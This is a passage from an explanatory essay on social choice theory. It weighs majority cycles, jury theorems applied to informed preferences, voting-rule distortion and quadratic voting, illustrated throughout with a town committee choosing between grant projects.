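Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, replies that the usual voting rules give different results in contrived examples but tend to agree when researchers apply them to real voters' preferences. The 19 ballots above are such a contrived example, since both of the workshop's victories are by a single vote. Mackie also rejects the inference about manipulation, which might go undetected in any one vote but not necessarily in all of them. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* criticizes Riker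 more broadly for treating what could happen as what does happen.

### How often majorities cycle

Estimates of how often cycles occur depend heavily on assumptions about voters. If every ranking of three options were equally likely, majorities would cycle in 5.6 percent of votes with three voters and in nearly 8.8 percent with a very large number. In simulations with 25 voters, the risk of a cycle rose from 8.4 percent with three options to 47.5 percent with ten. But Mackie points out that assuming all rankings are equally likely makes cycles as likely as possible. With even a slight departure from that assumption, the risk falls as the electorate grows.

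Records of actual votes support Mackie where electorates are large. Cycles occurred in 0.7 percent of 883 three-candidate contests extracted from ranked ballots in Electoral Reform Society elections, each with at least 350 voters. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government concludes that "virtually all real-world elections" have a candidate who would beat every other in a pairwise vote. Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online ranked-voting service, analysed 10,354 non-political polls and found cycles in 17 percent of those with at least 10 votes. The figure fell to 2.1 percent for polls with at least 100 votes and 1.2 percent for those with at least 300.

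A grant committee is more like Myers's small polls than a national election, and it may also be voting on how to divide money. If each member wants as much as possible for a different project, cycles are unavoidable. Suppose Ana wants money for the advice centre, Ben for the workshop and Carla for the insulation scheme, and the proposal gives Ana $60,000, Ben $40,000 and Carla nothing. Ben and Carla would prefer to give Ana nothing, Ben $60,000 and Carla $40,000. Ana and Carla would then prefer to give Ana $40,000, Ben nothing and Carla $60,000, and Ana and Ben would prefer the original proposal to that. Any other division can be defeated in the same way, because two members can always take money from the third and share it. Mackie notes that some legislatures nevertheless reach stable settlements by giving everyone a share, perhaps out of a concern for fairness.

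The rarity of cycles in large electorates weakens Riker's argument but not Black's. If residents chose the size of the insulation grant only by what suited their own households, their preferences could easily be single-peaked. The majority result would then be stable, but it would still be a compromise between what different households wanted.

### Standards set before the vote

A better reply to Black is that a correct answer can depend on human decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that judgments of taste may have no correct answer, and that many public decisions depend on normative facts, such as what is valuable or what ought to be done. It argues that a society can construct such facts before a vote, provided they do not depend on who votes, what the voters say to each other or how the organisers count the ballots. If the town council had resolved a year ago that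 help to the poorest households came first, Ana, Ben and Carla could judge as a question of fact which project met that resolution. Ben could judge this correctly even if he thought the resolution was mistaken.

The reply leaves the disagreement about weights to the people who write the standard. If they derive it from residents' own rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to their method too. David Estlund makes this point in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), an exchange with Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld. Grofman and Feld had argued that a common good may exist even though votes reflect it imperfectly, so Arrow's theorem casts no doubt on the common good itself. Estlund answers that the theorem covers every way of turning individual rankings into a collective one, so a common good defined as a function of each person's interests faces the same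 difficulty as a voting rule.

Estlund does not conclude that the common good is an illusion. He suggests that we could give up unrestricted domain, because people with some combinations of interests might be unable to form a political community at all. A definition of the community's good would not have to cover those cases. He admits that this approach requires explaining which combinations those are. A town council can avoid the problem by adopting a standard, but then the vote measures merit as the council defines it. Residents who weigh the goods differently have no reason to accept that the result shows what is best.

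Sometimes there seems to be no right answer only because the question is unclear. When a ballot asks "which project is best?" without giving a criterion, Ana answers a question about poverty, Ben one about reach and Carla one about how long savings last. All three can be correct even though their votes conflict. Estlund finds a similar problem in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's account of factions, whose members vote on what would benefit their faction while other citizens vote on what would benefit everyone. He argues that such a vote does not pool the voters' wisdom, because they are not answering the same question.

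The town could avoid this by asking about each respect separately. A majority could then be right or wrong about which project reached the most households. But someone would still have to decide how much each respect counts before the answers could produce an overall winner. Young similarly argues that Condorcet's reasoning applies wherever people agree on an objective and disagree about how to achieve it. His example is a central bank board whose members all want the highest long-run growth but differ over whether to raise interest rates.

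Young also argues that the two approaches are compatible and, under suitable conditions, lead to the same rule. The Kemeny rule picks the most probable ranking if ballots are judgments and a reasonable compromise if they are preferences. A community could therefore adopt the rule without settling the philosophical dispute, but it would have to settle the dispute before claiming that the winner had the most merit.

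### When the vote defines merit

Another way to guarantee a correct answer is to define it by the vote. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no other standard exists, the correct choice can be the one that a majority of an infinitely large electorate would make. Under this definition, a small committee can still be wrong because it may not represent the wider population. If 60 percent of a large town would choose the workshop, the chance that a majority of five randomly drawn residents also chooses it is about 68 percent, the same as the jury theorem gives for five voters with a competence of 0.6.

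But the figure no longer measures how well anyone judges projects. A randomly chosen resident's competence is now the share of the town on the majority's side, which exceeds one half by definition. The theorem now means only that a larger sample of residents is more likely to match the town's majority, whether or not that majority knows anything about the workshop.

If a community goes further and defines merit as whatever its own vote selects, even this kind of error becomes impossible. An audit showing that the winning project had helped nobody would not count against the result. Saying that the vote "revealed" the project with the most merit would mean only that the project won. The definition would also make merit depend on the voting rule. If the 19 residents switched from plurality to Borda, the project with the most merit would change from the insulation scheme to the advice centre,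 although nothing about either project had changed.

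## The view that majorities reveal what most people would want if informed

Voters who want different things can each be mistaken about how to get what they want, although Duncan Black saw no sense in calling a voter correct in such cases. Suppose Ana and Dev care only about their household savings. Ana's household would save $300 next year if the repair workshop continued and $200 if the advice centre did, so the workshop is the correct choice for her. She makes an error if a misleading leaflet persuades her to vote for the advice centre. Dev's household would save nothing through the workshop and $100 through the advice centre, so the advice centre is the correct choice for him. A vote between the two projects can then be judged by whether it picks the one that most voters would choose if they knew the facts.

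### A correct answer for each voter

The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this idea in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). As Baurmann and Brennan explain in *What Should the Voter Know?* (2009), Goldman assumes that democracy exists to promote citizens' ends, whether selfish or altruistic. Electing a politician leads to a set of outcomes, such as a level of employment, a cost of living and a crime rate, and each voter prefers some sets to others. In a contest between two candidates, every voter therefore faces what Goldman calls the core voter question: which candidate would produce the better set of outcomes from my point of view?

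A voter has "core knowledge" if they believe the true answer to the core question, and Goldman assumes that such a voter will vote accordingly. If all voters have core knowledge, majority rule guarantees that a majority get the outcomes they prefer. If core knowledge is widespread but not universal, this result can still be highly probable. Goldman values other political knowledge, such as familiarity with a candidate's record or personality, only as far as it helps voters answer the core question.

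Turning this thesis into a jury theorem requires changing one of Condorcet's assumptions. His theorem assumes that one option is correct in what Dietrich and Spiekermann call a "voter-independent sense". The generalised theorem replaces this with a separate truth for each voter i, namely the option xᵢ that i would prefer if fully informed. Voter i's competence is the probability that i votes for xᵢ. In a choice between two options, the majority wish is the option that more than half of the voters would prefer if fully informed.

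This definition does not refer to the votes, so the majority wish is fixed before anyone votes and can serve as the ground truth. But it depends on who the voters are. The majority wish of the five members is the workshop over the advice centre, by three to two. If Ana resigned and a neighbour with the same savings as Dev took her place, the majority wish would be the advice centre, even though neither project had changed.

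With three or more projects, this view extends naturally to the project that would beat each of the others in a pairwise vote among fully informed voters. Such a project may not exist, because majorities can form a cycle even when everyone accepts the same audit, as Ana, Ben and Carla did.

### When the majority gets its way

Miller had already generalised the jury theorem to conflicting interests in 1986, partly to answer Black. He defined a voter's true interest as the preference the voter would have if completely informed. Let M be the share of voters whose true interest is the majority wish, so that M is greater than one half. Let a be the average competence of these voters and b the average competence of the minority. The majority wish gets votes from members of the majority who judge correctly and from members of the minority who make a mistake, so its expected share of the vote is

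V = Ma + (1 − M)(1 − b).

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

V − ½ = M(a − ½) − (1 − M)(b − ½).

Each group helps its own side only to the extent that its competence exceeds one half, because people who choose by tossing a coin give both sides equal support. If a is above one half, the majority can expect to win when

M/(1 − M) > (b − ½)/(a − ½).

In words, the majority's advantage in numbers must exceed the minority's advantage in knowledge. If voters err independently, the actual vote share gets closer to V as the electorate grows, so in a large electorate the majority group almost always wins when the inequality holds and almost always loses when it is reversed. Condorcet's theorem is the special case in which M equals 1, so there is no minority.

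Suppose first that both groups have the same competence p. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 1, and the majority can expect to win however little people know, provided p is above one half. Mistakes do shrink its margin. More members of the majority than of the minority vote for the wrong side, simply because there are more of them. Miller calls this attenuation, and with equal competence it follows the formula

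V − ½ = 2(p − ½)(M − ½).

If each resident has a probability p of 0.6 of voting for the project they would want if informed, a project that 80 percent would want if informed gets only 56 percent of the vote on average. That project still wins, but a community that divided money in proportion to votes would give too much to the less popular one, even if voters on both sides were equally informed.

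Unequal competence can change the winner. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the workshop wins when 60 percent of voters would favour it if informed, as on the five-member committee.

| Majority's competence | Minority's competence | Workshop's expected vote | 5 voters | 10,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 51% | 52% | 98% |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 49% | 48% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 52% | 54% | over 99.9% |

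In the second row, the majority outnumbers the minority by 1.5 to 1, but the minority's competence exceeds one half by twice as much as the majority's, so the inequality fails. The only difference from the first row is that the minority has learned more. Average competence rises from 0.55 to 0.57, yet in a large town the workshop goes from being almost certain to win to being almost certain to lose. This is a problem for Goldman's claim that more core knowledge is always better for democracy, because the claim fails when the gains go mainly to the minority. If the majority catches up, as in the third row, the workshop wins again. Miller concludes that unequal information can undermine an electorate, and that a generally low level of information does much less harm.

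In *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, Goodin and Spiekermann (2014) derive the same condition for a large group, the Masses, and a small one, the Elites. If the Masses are five times as numerous and each member of the Elites has a competence of 0.7, the Masses need a competence above 0.54. When 100 Masses voters face 21 Elites, the Masses win 56 percent of the time if their competence is 0.55, but only 28 percent if it is 0.51.

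Goodin and Spiekermann also propose a remedy, in which the Masses hold a ballot among themselves before the election and then all vote for the option that wins it. The same option is correct for everyone in the group, so the original jury theorem applies to this preliminary ballot. When the Masses' competence is 0.51, the ballot raises their chance of winning the election from 28 to 58 percent. A well-organised minority can use the same method. If only the Elites do so, the Masses' chance falls from 56 to 16 percent, even when the Masses' competence is 0.55.

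The remedy works only if people know who shares their interests, which may be hard when they are unsure of their own. Households with old appliances could probably find one another, but people who might need debt advice in two years could not. The theorem also assumes that people vote for whatever they believe is best for them, whereas *The Perverse Politics of Polarization* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2023) shows that uncertainty about who gains can lead a majority to vote against its own preferences.

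### Simulated referendums and elections

Miller looked for these effects in two American National Election Studies, the 1984 survey that had asked people to compare Mondale with Reagan and a 1988 survey of 1,775 people. Respondents placed themselves and the two presidential candidates on the same scale for each issue. Miller used their answers to simulate two votes on each issue, a referendum and an election. In the referendum, everyone with a clear position voted for it. In the election, the same people voted for the candidate they believed was closer to them on that issue, and those who saw no difference or didn't know abstained. Any gap between the two results came from voters' ignorance of where the candidates stood.

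On defence spending in 1984, Reagan was the candidate who wanted more and Mondale the one who wanted less.

| Candidate thought to be closer | Respondents who wanted more spending | Respondents who wanted less |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 451 | 36 |
| Mondale | 41 | 431 |
| No difference or don't know | 113 | 102 |
| Total | 605 | 569 |

More spending won the referendum with 51.5 percent. In the election, 41 people who wanted more spending mistakenly voted for Mondale, and 36 who wanted less mistakenly voted for Reagan. These errors almost cancelled out, so Reagan still won, with 50.8 percent.

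Miller repeated the exercise for 16 issues, eight in each year. Most were policies, such as job guarantees and health insurance, and the rest were general questions about liberalism and conservatism. On average, barely 60 percent of voters correctly judged which side was closer to them. The election result still matched the referendum result on 12 of the 16 issues. The table shows the four reversals.

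| Issue | Year | Majority position's share in the referendum | Its share in the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to minorities | 1984 | 54.3% | 47.7% |
| Government services | 1984 | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| Cooperation with the Soviet Union | 1984 | 54.0% | 49.0% |
| Government services | 1988 | 53.9% | 49.5% |

If both sides had made errors at the same rate, those errors could have narrowed these majorities but not reversed them. Miller attributes the reversals to the minority's better knowledge of the candidates. On government services in 1984, abstention alone would have reversed the majority, because its supporters were more likely to be unable to tell the candidates apart. When Miller assumed that such people voted at random instead of abstaining, the majorities on the same four issues were reversed.

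The size of the majority mattered a great deal. Miller notes that all four reversals were among the seven issues, out of 16, with a majority below 55 percent. The average gap between referendum and election was 5.5 percentage points, which can easily overturn a small majority but not a large one. Kenneth Allen had found a similar pattern in an unpublished analysis of ten issues from 1964, three of which were reversed.

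On aid to minorities, the better-informed minority had a lower average income than the majority, though one might expect it to be richer and better educated. Miller suggests that people who care intensely about an issue learn more about it, and so make fewer mistakes when they vote. Elsa, who would save $800 through the insulation scheme, has more reason to study it than Ana, who would save $100. Reversals of this kind defeat the majority's wish, but someone who thinks strong preferences should count for more might welcome them.

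These simulations test only part of the theory. Miller treated respondents' stated positions as their true preferences, while acknowledging that some people would have held different positions if they had known more. A survey of this kind could show whether people who wanted more defence spending knew which candidate agreed with them, but not whether they would still have wanted it after learning what the money would buy. In a vote on projects, voters have no candidates to misjudge, so most of their errors would come from the step the simulations left out, which is working out what option serves their aims. Ana, for example, knows that she wants to save money, but she may not know which project would save her more.

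### Estimating what informed voters would choose

Other researchers have tried to estimate the missing step by comparing people who know different amounts about politics. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Larry Bartels describes his 1996 study of the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He compared the votes of well-informed and less-informed people with similar characteristics, and used the differences to estimate how each person would have voted if fully informed. For example, if well-informed people of a certain age, income and religion voted Republican more often than less-informed people of the same kind, he would infer that being informed makes such people more likely to vote Republican.

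Voters' actual choices fell about halfway between the fully informed choices and what coin tosses would have produced. Many of these errors cancelled out, but the popular vote still differed from the fully informed result by three percentage points on average, which could decide a close election. Incumbents did substantially better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats did slightly better.

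Later researchers extended the method to include turnout and found that knowledge had smaller effects on the result. In their simulations, more knowledge mainly made people more likely to vote and more committed to the side they already favoured, and the few changes of side largely cancelled out. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile exactly, but both suggest that ignorance moves national results by a few points at most. If so, a 65 to 35 vote probably matches what most people would want if informed, while a 51 to 49 vote is weak evidence of it. Ignorance may matter more in votes on local projects, where people have no party label to guide them.

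Opinion polls show how an imbalance can arise. *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* finds that poorly informed respondents choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they do respond. A small group with many well-informed members can therefore have a large effect on the result. Because informed people also tend to be affluent, polls can overstate how conservative the public is on economic questions. The poorer but better-informed minority in Miller's data seems to have been an exception. If poorly informed residents abstained or chose randomly more often in a town's vote on projects, the advice centre would suffer most, since its clients are poor and may be too busy to follow the campaign.

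### What counts as informed

All these estimates depend on who is counted as informed. Bartels's method uses the best-informed respondents to estimate what similar people would want if they knew as much. But people who follow politics closely may differ from others who seem similar in ways that surveys don't record, including their values. Some of the difference between their votes would then remain even if everyone had the same information.

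Well-informed people can also be wrong. Bartels reports that in a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. In 1996, most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, though it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Such misperceptions are often most common among people who know a lot about politics in general, perhaps because they pay more attention to what their party's leaders claim. An estimate of "fully informed" opinion that relies on these people will include some of their mistakes.

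Richard Lau and David Redlawsk applied a less demanding test to the same elections. They took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and opinions of the candidates' performance as given, and asked whether the voter had chosen the candidate who best fit those views. By this standard, about 70 percent of votes were correct. Bartels objects that the positions may rest on errors. A voter who opposed Reagan because of a false belief about inflation could count as voting correctly in Lau and Redlawsk's study, but wouldn't be voting as a fully informed person would.

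The political scientist James Fishkin proposed a more direct approach, which Goldman discusses and Baurmann and Brennan summarise. A representative sample of citizens would spend several days debating the issues with the candidates and then be polled. The town could do something similar with 50 residents and an audit of all three projects. This avoids guessing one person's informed preference from another person's vote. But the organisers would have to choose the documents and speakers, and anyone who disliked the result could say the residents had not been properly informed.

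*When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* suggests a standard that depends less on the judge's own opinions. Where well-informed people clearly disagree about a policy's effects, supporting or opposing it is not in itself a sign of ignorance. If two competent auditors disagreed about how much the insulation scheme would save, a resident could side with either and still count as informed. The standard works for facts that experts have studied but is less useful for a small local project that only its own staff know much about. Someone must also still decide which auditors are competent.

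That decision would matter a lot if officials could set aside a vote on the ground that informed residents would have chosen differently. *Making truth safe for democracy* distinguishes the claim that some people have better political knowledge from the claim that this knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power. Someone could accept that the majority wish is a fact, and that an auditor knows it better than most voters do, without concluding that the auditor should choose the project.

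A further difficulty arises if information changes what people value as well as what they believe. Miller's definition works well for Ana as long as she wants only to save money, because learning which project would save her more does not change her goal. But suppose she visits the advice centre, meets a family it saved from eviction, and decides that helping such families matters more to her than saving $100. Facts about her own savings would not have changed her mind. Bartels's method cannot separate changes in values from changes in beliefs, because it compares how people vote, not their reasons for voting that way.

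Baurmann and Brennan add that people cannot be sure in advance how they will value an outcome. A voter may want low taxes only if they don't lead to social unrest, and clean air only if it doesn't cost too much, and these conditions can change during a politician's term. A stricter definition of an informed preference would therefore include what people would know after living with the results of each choice. Nobody can know this before voting, and living with a project for a year might change what someone wants from it.

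If values can change in this way, a voter may have more than one informed preference, depending on what they learn and how they learn it. After reading a table of household savings, the committee would choose the workshop over the advice centre by three votes to two. If a visit to the centre changed only Ana's mind, the committee would choose the advice centre by the same margin. Both votes would be based on accurate information, but whoever chose between the table and the visit would determine which project won.

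## The view that value depends on how much people care

A perfectly informed majority can still choose the option that creates less value. Suppose 100 residents vote on a proposal that would give 51 of them a gain of 1 each and the other 49 a loss of 3 each. Everyone knows this, so the proposal passes by 51 votes to 49. The winners gain 51 in total and the losers lose 147, which leaves the town worse off by 96.

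This objection to majority rule comes from utilitarianism. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* traces it to Jeremy Bentham, who proposed at the end of the 18th century that government should maximise the sum of individual utilities, meaning how good an outcome is for each person. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, describe the conflict between utilitarianism and majority rule as one between the mean and the median. The median resident gains 1 from the proposal, but residents lose 0.96 on average.

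### How large the loss can be

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss, called distortion, in 2006. A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total benefit to the total benefit of the option the rule chooses. In the example, suppose the 51 residents get 1 each from project A and nothing from project B, while the 49 get nothing from A and 3 each from B. Project A wins and produces a total benefit of 51, but B would have produced 147, so the ratio here is about 2.9.

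If the 49 would get 300 each from B, the ratio would be 288, and larger stakes would raise it without limit. A bound therefore requires some limit on how much voters' stakes can differ. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) explains that without such a limit, no rule can guarantee substantially more than choosing an option at random.

One common assumption gives every voter a single unit of benefit to spread across the options. With two options, each member of the majority must value the winner at one half or more. If a share s of voters supports the winner, the worst case is that these voters are indifferent and their opponents care only about the loser. The winner's value then averages s/2 per voter and the loser's averages s/2 + (1 − s), so the loser's value is 2/s − 1 times the winner's. This ratio is 3 for a bare majority, 2.3 for a 60 percent majority and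 1.5 for an 80 percent majority.

Plurality rule can do much worse when there are many options. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues sketch the proof in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021). With n voters and m options, at least n/m voters rank the winner first. Each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its total value is at least n/m². No option can have a total above n, so the best option's total is at most m² times the winner's, or 400 times for a ballot with 20 projects. No rule that always names a single winner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Under the Borda rule, the ratio between the two totals has no finite bound.

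The other common assumption places voters and options in a space, such as a map of political opinions, and the aim is to minimise the total distance between the voters and the chosen option. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. A voter therefore can't be close to two options that are far apart, and even a voter who is indifferent between them is a substantial distance from both. With two options, the worst case for a majority of share s is again 2/s − 1. With m options, plurality's distortion is 2m − 1, according to *On the Distortion Value of the Elections with Abstention* (2018). If one option beats every other in a pairwise vote, its total distance from voters is at most three times the minimum.

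Such an option may not exist, but some rules achieve a distortion of 3 in every election. In one of them, Plurality Veto, each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the last option with a point wins. Only rules that use chance can do better, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) almost reaches the limit for those.

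| Rule | Each voter has one unit of benefit | Costs are distances |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, two options | 3 | 3 |
| Plurality, m options | proportional to m² | 2m − 1 |
| Best rule without chance | proportional to m² | 3 |
| Best rule with chance | proportional to √m | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

The √m figure comes from *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025). Choosing randomly helps because it avoids committing to the wrong side of a close vote, but a community may not want to award grants by lottery. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) prove in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that a lottery between just two options can always bring metric distortion below 3, though the guaranteed improvement is extremely small.

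Distortion also depends on how much information from the ballots the rule uses. Under the distance assumption, *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) reports that the best randomized rule has a distortion of 4 if it uses only the winner of each pairwise vote, and 3 if it also uses the margins. Getting close to 2.12 requires full rankings.

A distortion of 3 is less reassuring than it may seem. Under both assumptions, an indifferent majority has the same benefit or cost whichever option is chosen. Including this amount in both totals lowers the ratio, even though no decision could affect the amount. In the town's vote on the original proposal, the choice was between a change of −96 and no change, which can't be compared meaningfully as a ratio.

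Worst cases can also be unrepresentative. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a model in which the two options are the positions of two randomly chosen voters, and the distortion of majority rule is between 1.5 and 2. Voters' mistakes can also help if, as Miller suggested, people make fewer when they care more. Suppose each of the 51 mild supporters has a 62 percent chance of voting for the proposal and each of the 49 strong opponents has an 82 percent chance of voting against it. The proposal would then lose by about 60 votes to 40 on average. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that, with voters of this kind, plurality's distortion stays below a fixed limit however many options there are.

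### When the majority's choice is also the best

The simplest defence of majority rule is that it maximises total benefit when everyone has the same amount at stake, because the larger group then has more at stake in total. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proved a version of this in 1969. *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato 2014) replaces equal stakes with a weaker condition, which concerns each voter's benefit from the first of two options minus their benefit from the second. The median and mean of these differences must have the same sign for every pair of options. A majority prefers the first option if the median is positive, and the first option has the greater total benefit if the mean is positive. When the condition holds, the option with the greatest total benefit therefore beats every other option in pairwise votes.

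The committee's choice between the insulation scheme and the repair workshop fails this test. If the scheme replaced the workshop, the median change for a member would be a loss of $200, but the mean would be a gain of $160. The median and mean cannot have opposite signs when the mean is further from zero than the standard deviation of the changes, so majority voting is safest when one option is much better overall and people's stakes are fairly similar.

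To find how often the condition holds in large populations, Pivato treats voters' benefits as independent draws from one probability distribution. If the mean and median of every difference have the same sign in that distribution, as they do for a normal distribution with unequal means, the chance that they also have the same sign among the actual voters approaches 1 as the population grows. In his example with seven options and 10,000 voters, the chance is at least 97.5 percent. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) obtains similar results for the Borda rule and approval voting.

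These theorems don't show that the condition holds for any particular decision. If each resident independently had a 51 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 49 percent chance of losing 3, a larger town would be more likely to make the wrong choice. With 10,001 residents, the harmful proposal would win a majority about 98 percent of the time. Local projects often have lopsided effects like this. An insulation scheme, for example, saves a lot of money for a few households and little for the rest.

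Krishna and Morgan defend majority rule differently, by assuming that voting is voluntary and takes some effort. People vote only if their stake in the result, multiplied by the chance that their vote is pivotal, outweighs that effort, so those with more at stake vote more often. If 90 percent of the population slightly prefers one candidate and the other 10 percent cares more than nine times as strongly about the opponent, the minority's turnout rate is more than nine times as high and its candidate wins.

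The argument is short when costs are uniformly distributed. The ratio of expected votes for A to expected votes for B equals

(total stake of A's supporters ÷ total stake of B's supporters) × (chance that a vote for A is pivotal ÷ chance that a vote for B is pivotal).

A vote for the side that is behind is more likely to be pivotal. Suppose A's supporters had the larger total stake, but A was not expected to get more votes than B. The ratio of A's total stake to B's would be above 1, and the ratio of the chances that a vote for each side is pivotal would be at least 1. A would then be expected to get more votes than B, which is a contradiction. In a large electorate, the side with the larger total stake therefore wins almost every time.

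The model assumes that how hard it is for people to vote is unrelated to what they want. Clients of the advice centre who work irregular hours might find it harder to vote than homeowners do, and their turnout would then understate how much they care. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015) identify conditions under which the result holds and show that it can fail without them. The model also predicts very low turnout in large electorates, where a single vote almost never decides the outcome. People who vote out of duty would weaken the link between turnout and how much people care, and the link would disappear on a committee where all five members always vote.

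### The cost of asking people how much they care

A group could ask its members to report their stakes, but they would then have a reason to exaggerate. Economists' standard remedy is the pivotal mechanism. Each member reports a value, the proposal passes if the values add up to more than zero, and any member whose report changes the outcome pays for the loss this causes the others. Honest reporting is then always best, but the payments must leave the group. Suppose Elsa values a proposal at 3 and Ana values it at −2. It passes and Elsa pays 2. The proposal gives them a net benefit of 1 but the payment costs 2, so together they are worse off than if they had rejected it.

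In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner count such payments as losses and look for the rule with the greatest expected total benefit. They consider decisions on a single proposal and rules that are strategyproof, treat members alike, need no outside money and give nobody a reason to stay away. They prove that these rules cannot return any of the money to members. A member's refund cannot depend on their own report, since that would affect what they chose to report. But whatever the others report, that member could always report something that results in nobody paying, and then there would be no money for the refund.

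For many common distributions of values, including the uniform and the normal, the best rule is a qualified majority vote without payments, in which the proposal passes if the number of votes in favour reaches a fixed threshold. With two members whose values are uniformly distributed between −3 and 3, always making the best decision would produce an average total benefit of 1. Requiring both members to agree produces 0.75, and the pivotal mechanism produces 0.5 after subtracting payments.

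The threshold depends on how much each side cares on average. If supporters gain g on average and opponents lose l, then out of n voters the proposal needs

k = n × l/(g + l)

votes, rounded up. A simple majority is best when the two averages are equal. In the opening example, g is 1 and l is 3, so the threshold is 75 out of 100 and the harmful proposal fails.

A town can set this threshold only if it knows the averages before the vote. Drexl and Kleiner show that if the averages are uncertain enough, the pivotal mechanism can outperform every fixed threshold in a large population. Voting also loses its advantage if the rule may use chance. A group of four could randomly exclude one member, run the pivotal mechanism with the other three and give any payments they make to the excluded member. This produces an average total benefit of 1.22 with values distributed as before, compared with 1.13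 for the best voting rule.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting gives up strategyproofness to measure how much people care. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) defines it for a choice between two options. Members buy votes and pay the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The option with more votes wins.

Suppose the committee uses this method to choose between the workshop and the insulation scheme. Every member believes that one more vote would raise their side's chance of winning by one percentage point. An extra vote is therefore worth $2 to Ana, who has $200 at stake, and $8 to Elsa, who has $800 at stake. Once someone has bought v votes, buying slightly more costs 2v dollars per vote. Members keep buying until this price equals what an extra vote is worth to them, so Ana stops at one vote and Elsa at four.

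| Member | Amount at stake | Value of one more vote | Votes bought | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Carla (each) | $200 | $2 | 1 for the workshop | $1 |
| Dev | $600 | $6 | 3 for insulation | $9 |
| Elsa | $800 | $8 | 4 for insulation | $16 |

The insulation scheme wins seven votes to three, the same ratio as the total amounts at stake, $1,400 and $600. It would have lost three to two under one person, one vote. Funding programmes have tried quadratic voting, including Optimism in its first retroactive round.

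Only a quadratic price has this effect. If votes cost a flat $5 each, Ana would buy none, and Elsa would keep buying as long as each vote raised her chance by a full point. If the price of v votes were v³, the cost would rise at a rate of 3v², and Elsa would buy only twice as many votes as Ana despite having four times as much at stake.

The calculation requires all voters to believe that a vote has the same effect on the outcome. If Ana overestimated the effect fourfold, she would buy as many votes as Elsa. Lalley and Weyl show that even perfectly calculating voters would not all face the same chance of changing the outcome with an extra vote. When one side has more at stake on average, ordinary voters each buy a tiny number of votes, roughly in proportion to their stakes, and the margin stays about the same size however large the group is. A member of the other side with an extreme stake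 may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. But the probability that such a person is present falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters, so the expected loss from wrong decisions approaches zero as the group grows.

This theorem assumes that voters know their own stakes, that these stakes are drawn independently from a distribution everyone knows, and that voters respond optimally to one another. It measures only the quality of the decision and leaves out the payments, which Drexl and Kleiner count. When the two sides are evenly balanced on average, Lalley and Weyl's formula implies that total payments are about a quarter of the benefit of choosing correctly instead of tossing a coin. The group would lose this money unless it could return it.

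Members can also gain by colluding. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla agree to buy votes for their joint benefit. An extra vote is worth $6 to the three of them together, so each buys three votes and the workshop wins by nine to seven. If Dev and Elsa do the same, they buy seven votes each and win by 14 to nine. A colluding group multiplies its votes by its number of members, which favours large, well-organised groups over scattered people with the same total stake. With two options, real voters can't gain this way under majority voting, because each already casts a full vote for their preferred side. Drexl and Kleiner cite an argument by Bierbrauer and Hellwig that voting rules are the only ones that resist both collusion and uncertainty about what other people believe.

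False identities cause a similar problem. If Ana registered under six names, she could buy one vote under each and pay $6 for six votes instead of $36. The workshop would then win by eight votes to seven. Ordinary voting also fails if people can vote twice, but quadratic voting gives Elsa a further reason to pay someone else to buy votes for her, since two people buying two votes each would pay $8 in total, while she would pay $16 for all four.

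Another objection is that Lalley and Weyl measure a voter's stake by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. If Ana is poor and Elsa is rich, $200 may matter more to Ana's life than $800 does to Elsa's, but Elsa will still buy four times as many votes. A community can avoid this by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across several decisions. Votes then show which decisions matter most to each person, but not who has more at stake overall, because someone who cares deeply about every decision gets as many credits as someone who hardly cares about any.

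### Whether one person's gain can be compared with another's

Adding up benefits makes sense only if a unit of benefit means the same for everyone. Kenneth Arrow denied that it could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". One reason is that people's choices reveal only their own priorities. If we doubled all the numbers representing Elsa's utilities, they would fit her choices equally well, so her behaviour cannot show which set is correct. On this view, there is no fact about total benefit for a vote to reveal or miss. Giving each voter one unit to spread across the options doesn't solve the problem, because it treats everyone's unit as equal without evidence that it is.

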